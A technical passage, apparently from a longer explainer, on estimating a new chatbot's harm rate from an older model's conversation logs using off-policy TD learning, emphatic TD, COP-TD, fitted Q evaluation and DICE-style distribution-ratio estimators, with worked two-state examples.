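- Pπ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the candidate writes the reply.
- I is the identity matrix, so (I − γPπ)Φθ is each state's estimate minus the discounted average estimate for the state after it.
- r lists hπ(s), the candidate's probability of a harmful reply in each state.

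At the fixed point, the average TD error is zero for every feature, with each state weighted by its share of the log, as given by D. If each state had its own feature, D would cancel and the solution would be the true values. With fewer features than states, some errors usually remain, and D determines which states have the larger errors.

D also determines whether the updates converge. On average, each update multiplies the difference between the parameters and the fixed point by I − αA. With one parameter, this factor is 1 − αA, so the distance to the fixed point shrinks if A is positive and α is small, and grows if A is negative. With many parameters, the distance shrinks for small α if A is positive definite, which means that yᵀAy is above zero for every nonzero vector y.

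Sutton and colleagues prove this for data from the candidate itself by showing that the inner matrix D(I − γPπ) is positive definite. Its diagonal entries are positive and its other entries are zero or negative, so it is positive definite if, for every state, the row sum plus the column sum is positive. The row sum is (1 − γ)d(s), which is always positive. The column sum is d(s) minus γ times the share that state s would have after one more reply from the candidate. If d is the candidate's stationary distribution, one more reply leaves all the shares unchanged, so the column sum is also (1 − γ)d(s).

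With the log's shares, the column sum is negative for any state that would become more than 1/γ times as common if the candidate took over for one reply. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same sums to show that learning stays stable when the log's distribution is close enough to the candidate's. Stability is guaranteed if no state becomes more than (2 − γ)/γ times as common, which allows an increase of 22 percent at γ = 0.9 and only 2 percent at γ = 0.99. A candidate would fail this test if its bland first drafts doubled the demands for harsher ones. Failing does not prove that TD learning will diverge, but the developer no longer has a guarantee that it will stay stable.

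### Two states and an estimate that grows without limit

Take two states with a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so that the estimates are θ and 2θ. No reply is ever harmful, so the right answer is θ = 0. Suppose that the log produces updates only on the transition from the first state to the second, where both models act alike and ρ is 1. The TD error is

δ = 0 + γ · 2θ − θ = (2γ − 1)θ,

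so each update multiplies θ by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, that factor is 1.098, and after 100 updates θ is about 11,500 times its starting value. A developer who began with an estimate of 0.001 harmful replies would now have 11.5, from a log without a single one. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

The update raises the first estimate toward the second, but because the two share a parameter, the second rises by twice as much. In the candidate's own conversations, this growth could not continue, because every visit to the second state is followed by another transition, whose update would lower θ again. In the log, the old model may always leave the second state with replies that the candidate would never write. Those replies have a ratio of zero, so their updates do not lower θ. Language models rarely give a ratio of exactly zero, but a log may contain few of the heavily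 weighted replies needed to lower θ.

Sutton and colleagues give a complete version of the example. In both states, the old model goes left or right with equal probability. The candidate always goes right, which takes it to the second state and keeps it there. With γ = 0.9, A is −0.2 and the estimates diverge, even though the log contains every action the candidate would take. A would be +0.4 if the updates followed the candidate's own distribution, which is entirely in the second state.

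A is exactly zero when the first state's share of updates takes a certain value between those two cases. Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give this value as 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) for any γ above 0.5 in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*.

| Discount factor | Average number of steps ahead | Share of updates in the first state above which TD(0) diverges |
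|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 0.99975 | 4,000 | 0.1% |

In this example, estimates for a chat of eight replies are therefore fairly safe from divergence if each reply is one step, but not if each token is. The example is artificial, and Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* that the evidence for divergence comes from highly contrived cases. They add that many large systems avoid the problem by keeping the two policies similar. But a developer evaluating a new model cannot choose how similar it is to the old one.

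### Convergence to a wrong answer

Temporal-difference learning can also converge to a wrong estimate, which is harder to notice than divergence. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows that the error at the fixed point can be arbitrarily large, even when the features can represent the true value function almost perfectly.

Kolter's example also has two states. From either one, the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so θ = 1 is exact in the first state and wrong by 0.001 in the second. The fixed point depends on how often the log visits the first state. Kolter's formula gives the following results.

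| Share of the log in the first state | Estimate for the first state (true value 1) | Does TD(0) converge to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the target policy's own share) | 0.998 | Yes |
| 70% | 1.31 | Yes |
| 71% | 3.68 | Yes |
| 71.1% | 10.5 | Yes |
| 71.3% | −1.37 | No |
| 80% | 0.94 | No |

At 71 percent, TD(0) converges to an answer more than three times too high, and at 80 percent it diverges although the fixed point is nearly right. Whether TD(0) converges therefore does not show whether its fixed point is accurate. The error can be arbitrarily large because the solution is b/A, which grows without bound on either side of the point near 71 percent where A passes through zero. A negative number of harmful replies would be obviously wrong, but an estimate 31 percent too high would look plausible.

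When the data come from the target policy itself, the error at the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, by a theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that Kolter quotes. That is a factor of 8 at γ = 0.875 and 100 at γ = 0.99. No such bound holds for arbitrary logs. If the features could represent the true values exactly, the fixed point would be correct for any state shares that leave A invertible, but in Kolter's example an error of 0.001 in one feature is enough to break this guarantee.

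### Gradient TD and regularised corrections

TD(0) ignores the fact that changing θ also changes the estimate for the next state. Gradient TD methods take this into account by descending the slope of a quantity called the mean squared projected Bellman error,

(b − Aθ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aθ), with C = Φᵀ D Φ.

The mean squared projected Bellman error is zero exactly when Aθ = b. The average gradient step is proportional to AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ). Because A appears twice in this expression, a negative A no longer reverses the step's direction. In the complete two-state example, A is −0.2 and C is 2.5, so an exact gradient step shrinks θ by a fraction 0.016α, whereas TD(0) makes it grow by a fraction 0.2α.

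The log provides only samples of A, b and C, so these methods learn a second set of weights h, from which hᵀφ(s) predicts the TD error in state s. The two best-known versions use it differently:

GTD2: θ ← θ + α · ρ · [φ(s) − γφ(s′)] · hᵀφ(s)

TDC: θ ← θ + α · ρ · [δ · φ(s) − γ · hᵀφ(s) · φ(s′)]

TDC is the ordinary TD update plus a correction for the movement of the next state's estimate. The second set of weights, h, also needs a step size, which has made the methods hard to use. Ghiassian and colleagues compared them on small prediction problems, averaging over 200 runs. GTD2 generally learned more slowly than the other methods. TDC almost always did best with a second step size so small that h stayed near zero, which made it nearly identical to ordinary TD. The exception was Baird's counterexample (1995), a seven-state process on which TD diverges even though the features can represent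 the right answer exactly. Clipping the importance ratios at 1 did not stop TD from diverging there.

Ghiassian and colleagues' method, TDRC, adds a penalty of strength β that pulls h toward zero. With β = 1 throughout, it learned about as fast as TD where TD worked, and it converged on Baird's counterexample. However, when A is not positive definite, the convergence theorem requires β to be below a limit that depends on the problem. In Sutton and colleagues' two-state example, that limit is 0.2, and with β = 1 the average update diverges.

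When GTD2, TDC and TDRC converge, they reach the same fixed point as TD(0), the solution of Aθ = b. Both A and b contain D, which still holds each state's share of the log. Gradient TD would therefore settle reliably on 3.68 in Kolter's example at 71 percent. For a harm rate, the weights would fit best in the conversations that the old model tended to produce. If demands for harsher drafts make up 1 percent of the log and 2 percent of the candidate's conversations, they have half the influence on the fit that they should.

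Developers add a further error when they keep the step sizes constant. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) shows that, for methods with two step sizes, including TDC, the average of the estimates generally keeps a bias that a longer run does not remove. Smaller steps reduce this bias, and combining runs at different step sizes can cancel the largest part of it.

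### Target networks and over-parameterisation

Another remedy is to compute the next state's estimate from a frozen copy of the parameters, called a target network, that is refreshed only occasionally. Between refreshes, the target of each update stays fixed, so the problem becomes ordinary least-squares regression, as noted in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021). The "deadly triad" is the combination of shared parameters, estimates learned from other estimates, and another policy's data.

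Freezing the copy does not by itself prevent divergence. In the complete two-state example, if each regression runs to the end before the next refresh, the best fit to the targets is 2.7/2.5 = 1.08 times the old θ, so the estimate grows by 8 percent per refresh. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that, in general, target networks make the updates smoother but do not change where they end up. However, *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves convergence for nonlinear models on another policy's data, given regularity conditions and a well-chosen refresh interval. Che and colleagues reply that some logs cannot meet a condition of the proof, which in effect requires a full regression to shrink the estimates. The two-state example does not meet it, because each full regression multiplies the estimate by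 1.08.

A penalty on large parameters can force convergence, but it moves the fixed point. Che and colleagues cite a result that the penalised answer can be worse than leaving all the parameters at zero, which in a harm forecast would mean predicting no harm at all.

Che and colleagues' solution combines a target network with over-parameterisation, meaning more parameters than distinct state-action pairs in the log. On Baird's counterexample, over-parameterised TD diverges without a target network, and its error grows by a factor of 1.12 per update. With a target network, the error halves about every 180 updates. GTD2 also converges, but going by their figures, it needs roughly 150,000 updates to halve the error.

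Of the remedies here, only this combination gives an answer that does not depend on each state's share of the log. With enough parameters, the model can fit every logged transition exactly, leaving no errors for D to weight. The answer still depends on which states and actions appear in the log. For any that don't, the model extrapolates from the features, and Che and colleagues' error bound has a separate term for this.

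However, the guarantee is of little use for conversations, because another term in the bound grows as the rarest state-action pair in the log becomes rarer, and nearly every pair of prefix and reply in a chat log occurs only once. At γ = 0.875, that term is at least 64, although no value can exceed 8.

Che and colleagues also have a version for complete logged sequences, which is guaranteed to converge. It weights each transition out of a state-action pair by the importance ratio of the next action, divided by the sum of those ratios for that pair. If the pair occurs only once, the weight is 1 whatever the candidate's probabilities are, so the fitted values for the logged replies reflect how the old model continued those conversations. In their test on a small grid of rooms, where states recur, this normalisation worked well and prevented the divergence that raw ratios caused.

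### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation uses regression to estimate Q(s, a), the expected harm from state s onward if the next reply is a and the candidate writes everything after that. As van der Laan and Kallus (2025) describe it in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, each round computes the target R + γ · (the average of the current Q over the candidate's possible replies in s′) for every logged reply, then fits a new Q to all the targets by least squares. The next round repeats this with the new Q. The method needs no importance ratios, because the candidate can write replies to the logged prefix s′ and the current Q can score them. It also works with any standard regression model, which helps explain why it remains widely used.

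Without the fitting step, each round would multiply the largest error in Q over all states and replies by at most γ. It would also shrink a suitable average of the error over the candidate's own states. But the fitting step minimises the squared error averaged over the log, and a round can move Q further from the truth by that measure. The combined procedure may therefore be unstable, even though the update and the fitting step are each stable by their own measures. If the rounds converge with linear features, they reach a fixed point of the same form as TD's, with the log's shares of states and replies in D.

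The usual way to guarantee convergence is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that for every Q the model can represent, it can also represent the exact targets computed from that Q. The fitting step then adds no approximation error, and with unlimited data covering the candidate's states and replies, the method converges to the true values regardless of how often each appears in the log. This assumption is demanding, and a larger model may be further from meeting it. If a developer adds a feature for whether the user is angry, the model must also be able to represent the probability that the user will be angry after each possible reply. Van der Laan and Kallus also cite a proof that good coverage and the ability to represent the true values are not enough in general for accurate estimates from a reasonable amount of data. Their alternative to completeness keeps the regression and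 only reweights the logged rows to match the candidate's distribution instead of the log's.

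## Correcting TD updates to the target policy's stationary distribution

Off-policy TD learning can diverge, or settle on wrong values, because it updates each state as often as the old model's conversations reached it. The distribution ratio

w(s) = dπ(s) / dμ(s)

measures that mismatch one state at a time. If w(s) is 3, the state makes up three times as large a share of the candidate's conversations as of the log. Hallak and Mannor (2017), in *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation*, multiply each TD update by w(s) as well as by the importance ratio ρ of the logged reply:

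θ ← θ + α · w(s) · ρ · δ · φ(s).

A developer who knows w can also estimate the candidate's harm rate J(π) without a value function. The average of w(s) · ρ · Y over the log, where Y is the harm label, converges to Σ dμ(s) · w(s) · hπ(s), which equals J(π).

### A conversation with two states

Suppose that a conversation is always in one of two states, ordinary or risky, and that each model's replies fall into a few kinds.

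| State | Reply | Old model | New model | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Keeps the conversation ordinary | 98% | 96% | 0.98 |
| Ordinary | Lets it drift into the risky state | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Risky | Closes the topic, returning to ordinary | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Risky | Continues safely, staying risky | 49% | 69.5% | 1.42 |
| Risky | Harmful, staying risky | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

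In a risky state, the new model is half as likely as the old one to reply harmfully. But it enters that state twice as often and stays there longer.

In the long run, moves into the risky state balance moves out of it. If x is the risky state's share of the stationary distribution, then for the old model 0.02 · (1 − x) = 0.5 · x, so x is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. For the new model 0.04 · (1 − x) = 0.3 · x, so x is 2/17, or 11.8 percent. The distribution ratio, new to old, is (2/17)/(1/26) = 3.06 in the risky state and (15/17)/(25/26) = 0.918 in the ordinary one.

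The old model's harm rate is 1/26 of 1 percent, or 38.5 per 100,000 replies. The new model's is 2/17 of 0.5 percent, or 58.8.

A log of 100,000 replies from the old model contains about 38.5 harmful ones. If the developer corrects only for the change in reply probabilities, each harmful reply counts as 0.5 and the forecast is 19.2. The developer would predict that harm will halve, when it would rise by about half after release. Including the distribution ratio makes each harmful reply count as 0.5 × 3.06 = 1.53, which gives the correct forecast of 58.8.

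TD learning with ρ alone has the same error if its features do not distinguish the two states. With one constant feature, every state gets the same estimate θ, which implies a harm rate of (1 − γ)θ = 19.2 per 100,000 replies. Multiplying the updates by w raises this rate to 58.8.

The example assumes that there are only two states, that the developer can see which one a conversation is in, and that every probability is known. A real log contains none of this directly, and conversations may not have such states at all. The example also treats the log as one endless conversation. For tasks that end, *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines the long-run shares as if each finished sequence immediately restarted from the usual distribution of openings.

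### Why the weight restores convergence

With both weights, the matrix that governs the average update is

A = Σ dμ(s) · w(s) · Eμ[ρ · φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ | s]

= Σ dπ(s) · Eπ[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ | s]

= Φᵀ Dπ (I − γPπ) Φ,

where Dπ has the candidate's state shares on its diagonal. In the second line, ρ has turned an average over the old model's replies into one over the candidate's, and w has done the same for the states. The vector b changes in the same way. Both are now what TD would have had on the candidate's own conversations, so A is positive definite, the updates converge, and the error is again at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow.

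Hallak and Mannor illustrate the size of the effect with a row of 100 states. At each step, the logging policy moves left with probability 0.51 and the target policy moves right with probability 0.51. The policies are nearly identical, but the target policy spends about 50 times as much of its time in the rightmost state. Every step in the right half earns a reward of 1. With γ at 0.99 and one constant feature, TD converges to 11.92 when states are weighted by how often the logging policy visits them, and to 88.08 when they are weighted by how often the target policy does.

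An approximate w should help too. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (Gelada and Bellemare, 2019) gives an error bound for any state weighting that meets a stability condition. The bound is smallest when the weights equal the target policy's shares, and it changes continuously as the weights move away from them. Hallak and Mannor also show that if every w(s) is within a fraction ε of its true value, the resulting error in θ is at most a constant times ε. The constant includes the inverse of the on-policy A, so it can be large.

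They anticipate the objection that learning w exactly requires a separate entry for each state, in which case ordinary off-policy TD would reach the right values anyway. They reply that w can have its own features, chosen to suit it, and that errors in w matter less for the value function than errors in the value function itself. The second point doesn't apply to a harm rate computed directly from weighted labels. In the conversation example, all the harm occurs in the risky state, so if w is 10 percent too low there, the forecast is 10 percent too low.

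### The backward recursion

The developer has no conversations from the candidate in which to count dπ(s), so w has to come from the log. The key fact is that the share of replies in a state equals the share that flows into it, which Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, describe as conservation of flow:

dπ(s′) = Σ dπ(s) · π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a),

summed over all states s and replies a, where p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the user's next message leads to s′. Now replace dπ(s) by w(s) · dμ(s) and π(a|s) by ρ · μ(a|s), then divide both sides by dμ(s′):

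w(s′) = Σ [dμ(s) · μ(a|s) · p(s′|s,a) / dμ(s′)] · ρ · w(s).

By Bayes' rule, the bracket is the probability that a logged arrival in s′ came from state s by way of reply a. So

w(s′) = Eμ[ρ · w(s) | next state is s′].

A state's ratio, w, is the previous state's ratio times the reply's importance ratio, averaged over the logged transitions into that state. It therefore depends on what came before the state, unlike a value estimate, which depends on what comes after.

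In the conversation example, half of the log's arrivals in the risky state come from the ordinary state, with ρ = 2. Another 49 percent are safe continuations with ρ = 1.42, and 1 percent are harmful replies with ρ = 0.5. This gives

w(risky) = 0.5 × 2 × w(ordinary) + (0.49 × 1.42 + 0.01 × 0.5) × w(risky) = w(ordinary) + 0.7 × w(risky),

so w(risky) is 3.33 times w(ordinary). The equation for arrivals in the ordinary state gives the same proportion and adds nothing. To fix the level, we need one more fact, that w averages 1 over the log: (25/26) · w(ordinary) + (1/26) · w(risky) = 1. The solution is 0.918 and 3.06, as before.

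### COP-TD

Hallak and Mannor's algorithm, COP-TD (consistent off-policy TD), learns w and the value function together. In its simplest form it keeps a table of ratios, usually starting at 1, and does three things for each logged transition from s to s′:

1. It moves the ratio of the new state toward the value that the recursion requires: w(s′) ← w(s′) + α · [ρ · w(s) − w(s′)].
2. It normalises, replacing the table with the nearest one that has no negative entries and averages 1 over the log.
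3. It makes the TD update for s, multiplied by the current w(s) and by ρ.

If we replace the samples in the first step with exact averages, w in the risky state rises from 1 to 1.7 after one pass, 2.16 after two, 2.47 after three and 3.03 after ten. After k passes, w describes the state shares that would result if the candidate took over from the old model for k replies. The value after one pass already exceeds 1.22, the limit of plain TD's stability guarantee at γ = 0.9.

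Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.66, which is 1 − 0.04 − 0.3. The factor depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the candidate's conversations. In the row of 100 states it is about 0.9993, so halving the error takes around 1,000 passes.

COP-TD can also use more than one past step. The product of the last n importance ratios, multiplied by the ratio of the state n steps earlier, has the right average for every n. COP-TD can mix these estimates with weights that shrink by a factor β per step. Longer products speed up the correction but have more variance.

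Hallak and Mannor prove that in the table version, the estimate of w converges to its exact value and the value estimates converge to the on-policy solution. The proof requires that the discounted products have bounded variance and that the step size for the values shrink faster than the step size for the ratios. When the ratios are computed from features, Hallak and Mannor prove that the estimate of w converges to an approximation, but they don't prove that the value estimates then converge.

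The normalisation becomes essential when the ratio is approximated from features. Gelada and Bellemare prove for a symmetric special case that, without it, the only solution is w = 0 everywhere unless the features can represent the true ratio exactly. In their numerical tests of more general cases, repeated updates either shrank w to zero or made it diverge. The normalisation is also hard to do with a neural network, because each change to the parameters changes the ratios of all states at once.

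In experiments, the table version recovered the ratios for the row of 100 states after a million updates. On the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the estimates were good for positions and speeds that were common in the log and worse for rare ones. This is a problem for harm forecasts, where rare states matter most.

Hallak and Mannor also tried a variant that learns the logarithm of w, so that long products become sums. They present it as a heuristic, because it replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is never larger. On each of four test problems, at least one of COP-TD and this variant had a lower error than emphatic TD, with the clearest advantage in the row of 100 states. The comparison used the best settings found for each method and only ten runs, with no error bars. Testing two new methods against one existing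 method also favoured the new ones.

### The discounted version

Gelada and Bellemare mix a constant into the recursion:

w(s′) ← w(s′) + α · [γ̂ · ρ · w(s) + (1 − γ̂) − w(s′)].

The new discount factor γ̂ lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the γ in the value function. The constant 1 − γ̂ pulls every ratio toward 1. When the ratios are stored in a table, the updates now have a unique solution for any γ̂ below 1 and need no normalisation. The solution describes a process in which the candidate writes each reply, but with probability 1 − γ̂ the conversation restarts from a random logged state. This makes the method stable but leaves the correction incomplete, as the conversation example shows.

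| γ̂ | Ratio in the risky state | Forecast harm rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no state correction) | 1 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 29.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.55 | 49.1 |
| 0.99 | 3.00 | 57.7 |
| 1 (plain COP-TD) | 3.06 | 58.8 |

Below about 0.74, the forecast is still lower than the old model's 38.5, so the developer would still expect an improvement.

With linear features, Gelada and Bellemare's method is guaranteed to converge when γ̂ is below 1/√K, where K is the largest factor by which any state would become more common if the candidate took over for one reply. In the example, K is 1.7 and the limit is 0.77, at which the forecast is only 40. A developer who stayed within the guarantee would miss nearly all of the increase. The method may still converge above this limit, and a version that uses several earlier steps allows a larger γ̂.

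In their Atari experiments, a neural network learned a policy from data collected by pressing buttons at random, while a second output of the same network learned w. In Pong, where random play scores close to the minimum of −21, the discounted correction improved the learned policy for every γ̂ they tried except 0.9999, where the ratios drifted toward zero instead of diverging. A penalty that pushed the average ratio toward 1 also helped, but some runs diverged when the penalty had a large weight.

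With γ̂ at 0.99 and three runs per game, the correction helped in Seaquest, Breakout and Pong, made no noticeable difference in Asterix and slightly hurt performance in Space Invaders. To check that the gains came from the reweighting, Gelada and Bellemare trained the network to predict w without using it to reweight the updates. This made no difference except in Space Invaders, so the gains probably did not come from better internal features.

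Multiplying the network's loss by w, as the theory prescribes, made performance worse, probably because it increased the variance of the updates. Transitions were instead drawn from memory with probability proportional to w, which has the same effect on average. This leaves much of the data almost unused, so the memory was enlarged to 10 million frames.

These results are weak evidence for harm forecasting. Gelada and Bellemare measured how well the final policy played, which can improve even if the predicted score is far off. They checked the ratios only by looking at frames. High ratios went to frames in which the player returned the ball, and low ones to frames in which the opponent was about to score. These ratios differ in the right direction, but a harm forecast also needs their magnitudes to be accurate.

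Their recursion has no transition into an opening state, but the openings do not depend on the policy, so the ratio for those states can be set to 1. For a chatbot, this holds if the same users would send the same first messages to either model. The ratios then compare visits per conversation, and the developer has to rescale them if the candidate's conversations are longer or shorter than the logged ones.

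### Emphatic TD and its follow-on trace

Sutton, Mahmood and White's emphatic TD does not learn a ratio for each state. It carries a single number, the follow-on trace F, through the log:

F₀ = 1, Fₜ = 1 + γ · ρₜ₋₁ · Fₜ₋₁,

and multiplies the TD update at step t by Fₜ · ρₜ. The trace grows after replies that the candidate favours and shrinks after replies it would rarely write. A reply with ρ = 0 resets it to 1.

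Multiplying the average trace in each state by the state's share of the log gives the weights that emphatic TD applies:

f = dμ + γPπᵀdμ + (γPπᵀ)²dμ + … = (I − γPπᵀ)⁻¹ dμ.

Sutton and colleagues explain f through imagined excursions. Each starts in a random logged state and follows the candidate until discounting ends it. The weight f(s) is the expected number of replies an excursion spends in s. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it equals the distribution that discounted COP-TD targets when γ̂ equals γ. So emphatic TD does not fully correct to dπ either. If a developer used the normalised trace to weight harm labels in the conversation example, the forecast at γ = 0.9 would be 49.1 instead of 58.8.

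The partial correction is still enough for stability. With f on the diagonal, the column sums of the inner matrix are fᵀ(I − γPπ) = dμᵀ, which is positive for every logged state. Sutton and colleagues use this to prove that A is positive definite for any pair of policies with coverage. In their two-state example, where the estimates are θ and 2θ, the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 9.5, and A changes from −0.2 to +3.4. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) then proved that the full algorithm converges from off-policy data.

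Emphatic TD also has a better fixed point. *Generalized Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Hallak, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved the first bound on the fixed point's error and applied the method to Kolter's example. With 71 percent of the log in the first state, ordinary TD settles on 3.68 instead of 1. Emphatic TD weights the two states almost equally, at 50.2 and 49.8 percent, and its fixed point is 0.999.

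#### Infinite variance

The trace is a sum of products of importance ratios, so it has a milder form of the variance problem that ruins the weighting of whole conversations. In the example with estimates θ and 2θ, ρ is 2 for half of the logged replies and 0 for the other half. At γ = 0.9, each step multiplies an earlier state's contribution to the trace by 1.8 or 0. After t steps, the product of these factors has an average of 0.9ᵗ, which approaches zero, but its mean square is (0.5 × 1.8²)ᵗ = 1.62ᵗ, which grows without limit. In 50 simulated runs, most estimates quickly approached the correct value of zero, but a few jumped far away before returning.

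The problem is worse on Baird's counterexample. Emphatic TD provably converges there, but Zhang and Whiteson (2021), in *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control*, quote the standard textbook as saying that "it is nigh impossible to get consistent results" in experiments. On mountain car, an easier problem, Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017), in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, found that emphatic TD reached a lower final error than TD(0) but learned significantly more slowly on off-policy data.

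Hallak, Tamar and colleagues replaced γ in the trace with a separate decay rate β. At β = 0 the method is ordinary off-policy TD, at β = γ it is the original emphatic TD, and at β = 1 it weights by the full product of ratios. A smaller β reduces the variance but also weakens the correction. They guarantee finite variance when β is below an upper limit and bounded error when β is above a lower limit. Zhang and Whiteson point out that the upper limit can be smaller than the lower one, in which case no β satisfies both conditions.

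Language models are likely to have this problem. In the conversation example with γ at 0.875, the error bound requires β above 0.55. If a developer could compute ρ from the five kinds of reply in the table, the variance would be finite for any β up to 0.96, so any value between 0.55 and 0.96 would meet both conditions. But a log records the words of each reply, not its kind. If every reply has the mean squared ratio of 145 calculated earlier for 500 tokens, the variance is finite only for β below 1/√145, or 0.083, which is too low for the error bound.

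*Truncated* traces avoid infinite variance by keeping only the last n ratios. Zhang and Whiteson show that a long enough truncated trace keeps the stability of the original, and they give the first finite-sample error bounds for emphatic methods. *PER-ETD* (2021) restarts the trace at regular intervals. As the interval grows, the bias falls exponentially but the variance can rise exponentially, and a well-chosen length keeps the required amount of data polynomial. But short traces lose much of the correction. In the conversation example at γ = 0.9, keeping only the last two ratios would lower the forecast from 49 to 30, which is again below the old model's rate.

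The separate decay rate, β, has made little difference in practice. *Generalized Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* reports cases where the best β is far from γ, but in the tests in *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018), adding β made learning only somewhat faster and left the final error about the same, even though it gave the method an extra parameter to tune.

Conversations end, and Sutton and colleagues name regular endings as one reliable way to prevent unlimited growth. But by the eighth reply, the trace contains a product of seven ratios. With a mean square of 145 per reply, the product has a mean square of about 10¹⁵ before discounting, which is finite but no more useful than an infinite one.

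COP-TD can do better than the trace when states recur, because it averages over all the logged arrivals in a state, whereas the trace is a new, noisy estimate at every step. Consistent with this, Hallak and Mannor found that COP-TD was much less sensitive to its own β. But each COP-TD update still contains the importance ratio of one whole reply. Nachum and colleagues consider this a weakness of methods that use the backward recursion, because even single ratios can vary enough to disrupt the learning of w.

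## Estimating the distribution ratio from a fixed log

COP-TD and emphatic TD learn from a stream of transitions, updating the estimate once per transition. A deployment log is a fixed set of conversations. The developer can go through it many times but cannot collect more reactions from those users, so it makes more sense to solve for the ratio over the whole log at once. Both algorithms also need the old model's probability for each reply. The log may lack these probabilities because nobody stored them, or because it mixes several models and system prompts without recording which produced each reply.

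Since 2018, researchers have developed a series of estimators for fixed logs. Most have DICE in their names, for "distribution correction estimation".

### A minimax loss

By the backward recursion, w(s′) is the average of ρ · w(s) over the logged arrivals in s′. To check a proposed w directly, an analyst would need many arrivals in the same state, and a log usually has only one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, get around this with a test function f. They multiply each transition's error by f at the state of arrival and average over the log:

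L(w, f) = Eμ[(ρ · w(s) − w(s′)) · f(s′)].

The method divides w by its average to rule out w = 0, which would make L zero for every f. With w normalized this way, L is zero for every f if and only if w is correct. The method therefore looks for the f with the largest L² and changes w to reduce that maximum.

Suppose the analyst proposes w = 1 for both the ordinary and the risky state in the earlier conversation. Let f be 1 in the risky state and 0 in the ordinary one. Arrivals in the risky state make up 1/26 of the log and have an average ρ of 1.7, so L is (1.7 − 1)/26, or about 0.027.

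A more informative choice of f is the candidate's own value function. Over an endless log, the value function measures how much more harm than average will follow from a state, and it is 0.0147 higher in the risky state than in the ordinary one. L is then 0.027 × 0.0147, or 39.6 per 100,000, which is exactly the difference between the correct forecast of 58.8 and the forecast of 19.2 that w = 1 produces. Liu and colleagues prove that L always equals the error in the forecast when f is the value function. If the set of test functions includes the value function and its negative, the largest |L| is an upper limit on the error. The developer does not know the value function, so the set has to be broad enough to contain it.

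The test function can be a neural network trained in opposition to w. Liu and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require a search for the test function. For every pair of logged transitions, it multiplies the two errors and weights the product by a kernel, which measures how similar the two arrival states are. In a chat log, similarity between prefixes would have to replace repeated visits to the same state.

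An example with states arranged in a circle illustrates the gain. The logging policy usually steps clockwise and the target policy counterclockwise, so the variance of the product of importance ratios grows exponentially with the number of steps. But each policy spends equal time in every state, so the ratio w is 1 everywhere and each reward needs only the importance ratio of its own step.

But the loss still contains that single ratio, so the method requires one logging policy with known probabilities. For a 500-token reply, the loss also includes weights whose mean square is 145, as calculated earlier.

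### DualDICE's change of variables

DualDICE, the method of Nachum and colleagues, removes the importance ratio from the loss. It estimates a ratio for each pair of state and reply:

ζ(s,a) = (the pair's share of the candidate's replies) / (its share of the log).

With a single logging policy, ζ(s,a) = w(s) · ρ. The harm forecast is the average of ζ · Y over the log. The candidate's shares here are discounted, meaning that its conversations begin with a logged opening message and each reply is the last with probability 1 − γ. Gelada and Bellemare's version instead restarts from a random logged state.

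The derivation starts from the fact that ½mx² − nx has its minimum at x = n/m. Let m be a pair's share of the log and n its share of the candidate's replies. Summed over all pairs, the expression becomes

½ Eμ[x(s,a)²] − Eπ[x(s,a)],

and its minimum is at x = ζ. The first term is an average over the log, but the second is an average over conversations that the candidate has not had.

To replace the second term, treat x as a reward and let ν be its value function:

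ν(s,a) = x(s,a) + γ · E[ν(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the state after the user's next message and a′ is the candidate's reply to it. Write νₜ for the average of ν at step t of the candidate's conversations. The average of x at that step is νₜ − γνₜ₊₁, so

Eπ[x] = (1 − γ) · [(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + …] = (1 − γ) · ν₀.

Everything after the first step cancels. The objective now depends only on the log and on the candidate's replies to opening messages:

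½ Eμ[(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)])²] − (1 − γ) · E₀[ν(s₀,a₀)],

where E₀ is the average over those openings.

One obstacle remains. The square contains an average over everything the user might have typed next, and the log has only what the user did type. Squaring that single sample would add the variance of the user's reaction to the loss. But ½y² is also the maximum over ζ of ζy − ½ζ², which it reaches at ζ = y. With this substitution the user's reaction is no longer inside a square, so one sample is correct on average:

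min over ν, max over ζ: Eμ[ζ(s,a) · (ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) − ½ζ(s,a)²] − (1 − γ) · E₀[ν(s₀,a₀)].

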